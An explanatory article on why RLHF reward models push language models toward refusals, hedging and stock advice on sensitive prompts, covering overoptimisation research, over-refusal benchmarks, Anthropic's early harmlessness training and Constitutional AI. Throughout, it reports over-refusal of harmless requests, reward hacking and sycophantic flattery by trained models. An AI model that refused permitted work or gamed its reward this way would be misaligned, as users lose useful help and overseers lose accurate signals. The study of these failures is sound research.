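# How reward models push language models towards evasive answers on sensitive prompts, and how to correct it

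## What are reward models, and what happens when a policy optimises one too far?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a possible answer and returns a number that estimates how highly a person would rate that answer. Developers use reward models to train the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model trained only on web text can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on many such choices, then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because it defines a probability for every possible answer to a prompt.

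A reward model approximates human judgement imperfectly, and a policy trained to maximise its score can learn to exploit its errors. On requests about risky or delicate subjects, refusals, hedging and stock advice can score higher than a useful answer, even when that answer would harm no one. Anthropic's early assistants, from 2022, became known for this kind of evasion.

### From choices to scores

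Most later projects used variations of the method OpenAI developed for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three stages. First, contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. OpenAI then sampled four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, had contractors rank them, and trained the reward model on the rankings. (A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so this gathers comparisons much faster than showing two answers at once.) Finally, OpenAI trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts, using only the reward model to score its answers. This last stage needs no human labels, which makes RLHF affordable but also means that no person looks at most of the answers that shape the policy.

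The reward model is itself a language model, with the layer that predicts the next word swapped for one that outputs a number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired contests from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the answer the labeller chose, y⁻ for the one the labeller rejected, and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. The probability that a person prefers y⁺ is then

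P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

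averaged over all comparisons. If the chosen answer leads by two points the loss is 0.13; if it trails by two points the loss is 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly strong.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every score would not change it, so a high score means only that labellers are likely to prefer that answer to lower-scoring ones for the same prompt. The labellers' choices are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their choices also depended on OpenAI's instructions, which put helpfulness to the user first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A reward model trained on choices made under the evaluation instructions would have ranked some of the same answers differently.

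### From scores to a trained policy

Given a reward model, the developer looks for a policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts and over the policy's own answers:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, usually the one trained on written demonstrations. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they agree and grows as the policy favours answers the starting model would rarely give. The whole subtracted term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets its strength. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was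 trained on.

The exact solution to this objective, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) takes as its starting point, multiplies each answer's original probability by e raised to the power r(x, y)/β, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports training with β = 0.05. At that value, an answer that scores 0.1 above another would have its odds against the other multiplied by e², or about seven. Real runs stop short of the exact solution, and reward models differ in the spread of their scores, but a slight bias towards caution in the scores can still become a strong one in the policy.

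Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, is one of the two algorithms most used in practice to train a policy against a reward model. It compares the reward model's score for a sampled answer with the score predicted by a second network, the value model. It then raises the probability of answers that score above the prediction, lowers the probability of those that score below it, and clips each update so that one batch cannot change the policy much.

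*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model, a network typically about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt (64 in that paper), subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and the rest less likely. DeepSeek later used GRPO for its reasoning model R1, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

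GRPO computes each answer's training signal by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the signals are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. If the gaps between the scores were ten times smaller, the signals would be the same. This gives extra weight to prompts whose answers barely differ in score, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among GRPO's biases. A refusal that scores slightly above the other answers in its group can therefore be reinforced as strongly as one that scores far above them.

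### The score that peaks and falls

Overoptimisation means training a policy so far against an imperfect reward model that its score keeps rising while the quality the score is meant to measure stalls or falls. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same test. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* that an overoptimised policy does get better at the test, on new prompts as well as old ones. The problem is that the test doesn't accurately measure the intended quality.

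Measuring the effect with people would mean paying for new human judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as ground truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies alone and measured the gold score at each step.

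They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy untouched: it draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly with the KL penalty switched off. To put both on one scale they used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n the divergence follows directly from the number of samples, as log n − (n − 1)/n. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the curves that fitted were

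best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where R is the gold score, a governs the early gain, and b governs the damage that builds up with distance. (The paper writes α and β for these.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and needs about 2.7 times that distance to lose all it gained. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples and then tested it at up to 60,000, where it still held. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

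A worked example shows the shape of the best-of-n curve. It uses a = 1 and b = 0.2 for easy arithmetic, and assumes the proxy score rises by one point per unit of d.

| Distance d | Samples n (approx.) | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 150 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3.0 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 24 million | 4.0 | 0.80 |

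Between the second row and the last, the proxy score quadruples, but the true score ends where it started. A developer who watched only the proxy score would have no reason to stop optimising.

One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten sampled answers, the one the proxy scored highest was a sponge. Among a hundred, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in the average. The gold model's score for the pothole answer also shows that the "truth" in this experiment was another fallible reward model.

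Gao and colleagues separate two effects to explain why the true score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy equals the true score plus well-behaved random noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise, so the true score rises less than the proxy suggests, but it still rises. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length and keeps favouring it past the point where more words help.

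Overoptimisation did less damage when the proxy reward model was larger or had more training data, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would have, but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. Taken at face value, it means the penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct what the reward model favours.

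### What later work confirmed and what it changed

The 2022 experiment was entirely synthetic, which left open whether real reward models behave the same way. Anthropic had already seen a version of the effect with human labels. According to Lambert's *Over Optimization*, its researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect in mathematics, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve to 14 publicly available reward models and measured the gap between proxy and true reward for each. The size of that gap accounted for more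 than 70% of the variation in how well policies performed after PPO training.

Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar decay in these policies once they move far from their starting point. For methods that do use a reward model, it reports that retraining that model on fresh feedback slows the decay, but by less each round.

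Gao and colleagues found no clean rule linking the amount of preference data to how far a policy can safely move from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. It proves, under a simplified model, that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the true gain can grow no faster than roughly the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. Moving much beyond a divergence of log M therefore risks overoptimisation and offers no further gain. The predicted dependence on M fitted well when a gold model of 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of M, increasing the data tenfold, from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million, raises it by less than a tenth. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or on a policy during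 training.

True quality does not always rise and then fall as optimisation continues. A reward model that scored every answer exactly one point too high would be inaccurate but safe to optimise, because the ranking of answers would not change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example and cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality may rise throughout, fall from the outset, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the answers that optimisation makes more common.

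Optimising a reward too far can visibly worsen a model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said, then withdrew it within days. By Lambert's account, a reward built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards, while the standard offline tests looked good. Hand-built rewards fail in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose training reward was about 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent was earning reward for searching often and for citations that looked well grounded.

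Two papers describe cases closer to evasion. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. Those accuracies come from only 84 test cases, but on a larger set of 320, the finished model got 141 questions wrong that the original had got right, and only 4 right that the original had got wrong. The policy had learned to stay non-committal, and its answers had grown longer and more lawyerly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows a reward model that had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Refusals often open with an apology, so a policy trained against that reward model could easily drift towards refusing.

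A policy can also become overcautious because of the labels used to train its reward model, a cause the gold-model experiment leaves out. Gao and colleagues name the gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want as their main limitation. If labellers picked the refusal whenever a subject looked dangerous, a reward model that favours refusals accurately reflects their choices. A larger reward model, more comparisons of the same kind or an earlier stop would then help little, because the error is in the labels or the instructions given to labellers.

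### Evasive answers and how to count them

An evasive answer avoids the substance of a request by refusing, changing the subject or giving stock advice. Sometimes that is the right response. Over-refusal, also called false refusal, is the narrower case where the policy refuses a request that the developer's own rules would allow. It is most common on borderline prompts, which look dangerous, or could serve good and bad ends, but have a harmless and useful answer. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives the well-known example of a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Christmas Crack is a sweet made of toffee and chocolate on crackers, but a model that reacts only to the word "Crack" will refuse because it mistakes the request for one about illegal drugs.

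Meta built a set of 210 borderline prompts and trained versions of the model with increasing amounts of safety data, up to about 100,000 examples alongside 900,000 for helpfulness. False refusals became more frequent as the safety data grew. Even with all the safety data included, the model falsely refused only around 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but the rate was far higher on the borderline set. The average score from Meta's helpfulness reward model barely changed as safety data was added. An average over everyday requests can miss a change that affects almost only a small class of prompts, so over-refusal needs separate tests.

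*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) combines safe and unsafe prompts so that a model can't score well by obeying every request or refusing every request. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence inside video games, definitions and historical events. It also has 200 clearly unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, killing a Python process (a running computer program) becomes killing a person. A model that reacts only to the verb will treat both prompts alike, so it has to take in the whole sentence to do well on both sets.

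The results for 2023 models show why a test needs both safe and unsafe prompts. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts, but only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Llama 2 with its original system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and 99.5% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and 97.5% of the unsafe ones. Without the system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused only 14% of the safe prompts and still fully complied with none of the unsafe ones. Neither the reward nor the model's training had changed, so a good part of Llama 2's caution came from the system prompt.

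For the rest, Röttger and colleagues suggest that words such as "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during safety training, so the models reacted more to the words than to their meaning. They could not check this because Meta had not published the training data. Lambert observes that such complaints faded quickly after 2023, and the rates for current models are a separate matter.

XSTest can miss evasive answers. Its annotators counted an answer as a refusal if it offered only alternatives to what the user had asked for, and they had a separate category for answers that refuse and then help anyway. But they counted any direct attempt at the question as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant, so a policy that has learned to reply with vague generalities can pass the safe half of the test without giving one useful answer. The prompts are also single English sentences, so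 a good score proves little about longer or subtler requests.

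## How did the first harmlessness training produce evasive assistants?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early Anthropic policies that gave the same exaggerated replies to every remotely sensitive question. If a user expressed any displeasure, these policies recommended therapy or other professional help. Such replies greatly limited the policies' usefulness. The researchers blamed the options they had asked workers to choose between and the way they had balanced helpfulness and harmlessness during reinforcement learning.

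### Asking workers for the worse answer

Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. For the harmlessness set, workers acted as a red team, trying to provoke bad behaviour such as abusive language or help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer at each turn. The first round, with a model of 52 billion parameters, produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons. When Anthropic trained its reward models (called "preference models" in its papers), it reversed the red-team choices, so that the answer the worker had not picked earned the higher score.

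*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for asking the red team to pick the worse of two answers. Showing two answers per turn gave the red team twice as many chances to catch a failure, and the choices also served as training data for a reward model. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined and let the red team decide what it covered.

Within a single comparison, it makes little difference whether workers pick the better or the worse answer, because either choice ranks the pair. But the chat continued from whichever answer the worker picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve from turn to turn while red-team conversations deteriorated. After the first turn of a red-team conversation, both candidate answers followed a reply chosen for its harmfulness, and neither was likely to show how to handle a dangerous request well.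 According to Bai and colleagues, the data covered what models should not do but not what they should do.

In early versions of the experiment, Anthropic instead asked workers to choose the least harmful answer. Some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful answers while rewarding harmless ones, and they often made mistakes.

With data like this, a policy could score very well on red-team prompts by recognising harmful requests and replying with something like "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues expected a policy to learn this behaviour much earlier than helpfulness, because recognising a harmful request takes far less skill than answering a legitimate one well.

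One of Anthropic's red-teaming experiments suggests that the reward model was a source of the evasion, because the experiment involved no reinforcement learning. Ganguli and colleagues took a language model whose only safety measure was a prompt full of examples of good behaviour and drew 16 answers to each message. They ranked the answers with a reward model and showed the red team only the top two. These systems were the hardest to provoke of the four types tested, and the researchers had the impression that they tended to stay harmless by being evasive. Choosing the best of 16 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.8 from the starting model, so it can only favour answers the model already gives fairly often. The starting model must therefore have produced some evasive answers before any reward was applied, and the reward model ranked them near the top.

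The helpfulness data may also have encouraged the therapy advice. In its detailed instructions for the helpfulness task, Anthropic told workers that on important or sensitive questions the assistant should be even more humble and encourage them to seek expert advice. A worker who followed those instructions would have favoured the answer that mentioned a therapist. How much this added to the effect of the red-team data is unknown.

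### Harmlessness scores beyond the usual range

Bai and colleagues examined the effect of training by comparing two sets of scores from the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. The first set, for the answers in the human comparisons, showed the normal range for each type of data. The second set tracked the average score of a policy's answers to new prompts, measured repeatedly during reinforcement learning.

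The policy's average score stayed within the normal range for helpfulness data on helpfulness prompts, but on red-team prompts it rose to a level that few of the human-labelled answers in the red-team data had reached. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness. They expected such a policy to be very hard to provoke and not very helpful.

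Few labelled answers scored that high, so the reward model had little data for distinguishing a curt refusal from a thoughtful one, and training did little to teach the policy the difference. The highest-scoring answers in the red-team data probably didn't set a high standard either, because workers had spent those conversations trying to elicit harmful answers, and a plain refusal would have compared well with most of what they got.

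All the numbers here come from the reward model whose accuracy is in question, so this evidence is weaker than the gold-model experiment by Gao and colleagues. It shows that the policy was optimized much further for one goal than for the other, but not that people thought less of the answers as the score rose.

The KL penalty did little to constrain the policy. Anthropic set its coefficient at 0.001, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 0.1 points higher than another is predicted to be preferred about 52.5% of the time. The researchers thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary.

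### What each kind of data taught the reward model

The two sets of comparisons also had opposing effects on the reward model. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures that ran from all helpfulness data to all red-team data in steps of 10%. Each mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so differences in accuracy could not come from the amount of data. They repeated this for models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and tested each on new comparisons of both kinds.

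Reward models trained on only one kind of data, helpfulness or red-team, did far worse on the other than the 50% expected by chance. A reward model trained only on red-team data picked the more helpful answer much less than half the time, so it had learned to prefer the less helpful one, even in conversations where the worker simply wanted help. One trained only on helpfulness data tended to prefer the more harmful answer.

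Training on mixed data largely removed the conflict in large models. Their accuracy was fairly flat across most mixes and dropped steeply only when nearly all the data was of one kind, while small models had a narrower best range. The researchers suggested that a reward model trained on both kinds may first identify the kind of conversation and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models would do this better because they are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, the method should fail on borderline prompts, because a harmless question that resembles a red-team attack would be judged by the red-team standard, which favours refusals. The accuracy tests could easily miss this, because they drew on the same two collections as the training data and had no separate category for borderline prompts.

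A second experiment kept all the data and changed how much the harmlessness errors counted:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss,

with λ set to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy across the two kinds of data was better at a λ of 2 or 3 than at 1, presumably because the full data set contained more helpfulness comparisons. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) returns to this conflict with small open models.

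Policies trained with large reward models still became evasive, even though these results make the reward models look well balanced. Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks two existing answers as the worker did. A reward model can do this well and still give its highest scores on red-team prompts to flat refusals, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy towards the answers that score highest.

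### A partial fix and the "hostage negotiator"

As an immediate remedy, Anthropic used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The reward model did not change, but the policy trained more on requests where only a useful answer scored well. Bai and colleagues say this partly solved the problem. By changing the balance of prompts, they could produce models that avoided sensitive topics almost entirely or models that nearly always engaged with them.

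With the extra prompts, helpfulness prompts made up a large share of those used to train the final policy, and the researchers suspected this was why the policy did not seem to improve on red-team comparisons. They measured this during training by checking how often the policy gave a higher probability to the better answer in a human comparison.

The finished assistant was also evasive. To avoid picking flattering examples, Anthropic sampled 17 answers to each of a set of sensitive questions, ranked them with the reward model and published the median one. When a user asked what to do if they no longer wanted to live, the assistant replied that it didn't understand the question. It gave much the same reply to someone who asked why their aunt tied them to a radiator. But when a user asked which essential oils to take for a kidney infection, it recommended oregano and clove and suggested how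 many drops to apply. Its caution depended more on the tone of the question than on how dangerous the answer could be. Occasionally the model ended the conversation with an empty answer to a sensitive question, and the published samples leave those out.

Collecting more red-team data of the same kind would not have helped much. If workers regard refusing as the least harmful response, a policy quickly learns to refuse, and the data contains no better response for it to learn. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. To train one, they planned to have workers choose the best possible response to a harmful request, so that the data would include good answers as well as bad ones.

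### Constitutional AI changes the labels

Eight months later, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different solution. It also stated more bluntly that crowdworkers had caused the problem by rewarding evasive responses to harmful inputs. An assistant trained on their choices often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

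The April paper had stressed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. But if the workers' own choices were the cause, adding helpfulness prompts would only reduce the evasiveness without removing its source. The new method replaced all the human harmlessness labels in two stages.

In the first stage, Anthropic gave red-team prompts to a model trained only to be helpful. The model answered, criticised its answer according to a written principle, and rewrote it. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app. Its revision explained that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and could lead to legal trouble. The model revised its answer to each of about 183,000 prompts four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Anthropic then trained a fresh model on the revisions,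 along with helpful answers to ordinary requests. Because the revisions were rarely evasive, this model already tended to discuss sensitive subjects when reinforcement learning began.

In the second stage, that model wrote two answers to each red-team prompt. Anthropic gave another language model the conversation, both answers and a principle for choosing between them, such as picking the reply "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities this second model assigned to the two answers became the label. Anthropic trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these labels and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as before.

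None of the 16 judging principles mentions evasion or refusal. Three discourage answers that sound preachy, accusatory or condemnatory, and others favour helpful or thoughtful ones. The source of the answers probably mattered as much as the principles. In the older data, the better of two answers was often still bad. In the newer data, both answers came from a model trained to engage, so the reward model could learn from the comparisons to tell a good explanation from a poor one.

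Anthropic still uses a written constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets the goal of a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring".

### New instructions for the human judges

Anthropic tested the models by having crowdworkers talk to two at a time and choose the better answer at each turn. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. They converted the results to Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means crowdworkers prefer that model's answer about 64% of the time.

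The constitutional models were significantly more harmless than the models trained with human labels, and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, the resulting model was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The model from the first stage alone was more harmful than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the result depended on the reinforcement learning as well as the revisions.

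However, Anthropic told these judges to prefer an answer that gave an explanation over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. In the earlier project, workers had chosen the more harmless answer. The older type of model was trained with a reward model that had learned from those earlier choices, so part of its deficit in harmlessness came from a standard it had not been trained to meet.

Bai and colleagues found that the harmlessness rating of the model trained on human labels fell in the later stages of training, which they attribute to growing evasiveness. Anthropic also trained a separate model to predict how workers would rate the harm in a conversation from 0 to 4, and used it to score answers to 64 hand-picked red-team prompts. The model trained on human labels kept getting less harmful on this measure, though the researchers warn that the score may be poorly calibrated. Together,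 the two measures suggest that the judges were penalising the model's refusals, and that its answers had not become more dangerous.

In one published example, a model trained on human labels was asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, and replied that it could not respond to this content. The constitutional model described disparities in arrests, charges, sentencing and legal defence. Asked about the best career path for a woman, the model trained on human labels again replied that it was unable to respond, while the constitutional model gave rather general career advice. The researchers describe their constitutional model as "virtually never evasive", but they based this on reading its answers and did not count the evasive ones.

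All the December policies trained on the same prompts during reinforcement learning, so the prompt mix used as the April fix cannot explain the contrast. The constitutional models differed from the others in their labels, the answers being labelled and their starting point, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three differences. It also mainly tested whether a model explains its refusals. An explained refusal is an improvement when the request is harmful, but it is still an over-refusal when a borderline prompt has a harmless answer.

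### Overtraining produces a new formula

Overtraining also caused problems in constitutional models. Bai and colleagues report that overtrained models became too harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. One of these models, asked whether white people are superior to other races, correctly said no and explained why. It then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more.

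The therapy advice also reappeared in one of the side-by-side samples, where a user asked whether Asians can be trusted. The constitutional model condemned the stereotype, urged the user to educate themselves about racism and suggested therapy if they struggled with these issues. Under the new labels, evasive answers no longer earned a high reward, but a policy could still learn to repeat phrases that scored well with the reward model, whether or not they suited the person asking.

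Anthropic rewrote some principles to discourage overreactive or accusatory responses. It also drew a principle at random for each label, which made the reward model more robust than using a single principle throughout.

The third remedy was to make the labels less certain. With a label of 1 or 0, the reward model can always reduce its Bradley-Terry loss a little more by widening the gap between the two answers' scores. With a label of 0.6, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. At 0.8 the best gap is about 1.4 points, and at 0.99 it is 4.6. Keeping the judge's own probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. But when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Anthropic therefore limited them to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more.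 Without that limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers judged most of these improvements by reading samples, and they give no figures for how often the stock phrases appeared before or after.

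## Why can refusing earn the highest score on a sensitive prompt?

A reward model can score a good answer above a refusal and still train the policy to refuse. This can happen when the penalty for an answer judged harmful is much larger than the gain from one judged useful, and the policy can't predict which judgment its answer will get. A refusal scores slightly below a useful answer but avoids the risk of the penalty, so it can have the higher average score.

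### A toy model of the choice

Take a sensitive prompt that the policy can either answer in full or refuse. A full answer scores +1 if the scorer judges it harmless and −4 if the scorer judges it harmful. A refusal always scores 0.8. These are illustrative numbers, not measurements. If q is the probability of a harmful verdict, the average score of a full answer is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−4) = 1 − 5q.

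Refusing has the higher average score when q exceeds 4%, because 1 − 5q is then below 0.8. At q = 20%, a full answer still outscores a refusal four times out of five, but its average score is 0.

The 4% threshold is the refusal's shortfall (0.2 points below a harmless full answer) divided by the penalty for a harmful verdict (5 points). Lowering the refusal's score to 0.5 would raise the threshold to 10%, and halving the penalty would raise it to 8%. If a refusal scored as much as the best full answer, any chance of a harmful verdict would favour refusing. Anthropic's early red-team data pushed reward models towards scoring refusals that highly, because it contained few good answers that a model could learn to score above a refusal.

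In this model, the policy is right to refuse if a fifth of full answers really would help someone do serious damage and −4 is a fair score for that. On a borderline prompt, however, a useful answer does no harm, so q is the scorer's false-alarm rate. A rate of 5% is enough to make refusing the better choice here, even though a classifier with that rate may look accurate in a test.

Hedging can also score highest by the same arithmetic. Suppose a vague answer scores 0.9 when the scorer judges it harmless and has a 1% chance of being judged harmful. Its average score is 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 4, or about 0.85, which is higher than a refusal's and, whenever q is above 3%, higher than a full answer's. A policy trained on these scores would learn to give stock advice.

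### How training enlarges a small lead

As a formula, the policy that maximises the score minus the KL penalty (whose strength is β) is

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r and put the result back into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The policy has no influence on Z(x), and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so nothing can do better than π\*.

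In the toy model, the odds of refusing are therefore the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the refusal's lead in average score. Suppose the starting model refuses 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that q is 20%, which makes the gap 0.8. At β = 0.2 the multiplier is e⁴, or about 55, and refusals rise to about 74% of responses. At β = 0.1 it is e⁸, or about 3,000, and refusals rise above 99%.

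| Chance of a harmful verdict | Average score of a full answer | Refusals at β = 0.2 | Refusals at β = 0.1 | Refusals at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 4% | 0.8 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 6% | 0.7 | 8% | 13% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 19% | 51% | 96% |
| 20% | 0.0 | 74% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.8 points means that labellers would choose the refusal about 69% of the time and the full answer about 31%. Yet at β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the full answer less than 1% of the time. At β = 1, the same lead would only raise refusals from 5% to about 10%.

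These figures describe the optimum, not real training runs, and the model behind them treats full answers as a single option whose score the policy can't predict. A trained reward model always gives the same text the same score, so the uncertainty comes from what the policy hasn't learned about the reward model.

The outcome changes if the policy can learn which full answers the scorer accepts. Suppose the 20% of full answers judged harmful all contain exact doses, and the policy learns to leave doses out. It starts with 5% refusals, 76% full answers that score +1, and 19% that score −4. The average score of a full answer is still 0, but at β = 0.1 the optimal policy refuses less than 1% of the time and almost always gives an acceptable full answer. A harsh scorer produces evasion when its scores depend on the request itself, or on features of the answer that the policy can't separate from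 the useful content.

### When every answer to a prompt scores badly

A reward model might give low scores to every answer to a sensitive prompt, including refusals, or it might give low scores only to substantive answers. In single-turn training, where the policy writes one answer to each prompt, only the difference in score between substantive answers and refusals affects what the policy learns.

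If the scorer subtracted three points from every score in the toy model, the full answer would average −3 and the refusal would score −2.2. The gap would still be 0.8, so refusals would still rise to 74% at β = 0.2. In general, adding a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for π\* by e^(c(x)/β), which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* states this as a lemma and calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

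The constant also drops out of the average training update (the expected gradient). It contributes c(x) multiplied by the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the policy's own answers. That average is zero because it equals the gradient of the policy's total probability, which is always one. The argument works only if the policy has no influence on which prompts it receives. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes this setting as a one-step problem, in which the prompt is the situation, the whole answer is the action, and new prompts come from a fixed distribution.

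The constant cancels on average but not necessarily in each batch. Suppose a developer trains on raw scores, sampling groups of eight answers from a policy that refuses 5% of the time, and every answer, refusals included, scores about −3. About two-thirds of the groups would contain no refusal. In those groups, training would make all eight full answers less likely, and refusals would gain some of the lost probability. In the other groups, training would push refusals down hard enough to balance this out over many batches.

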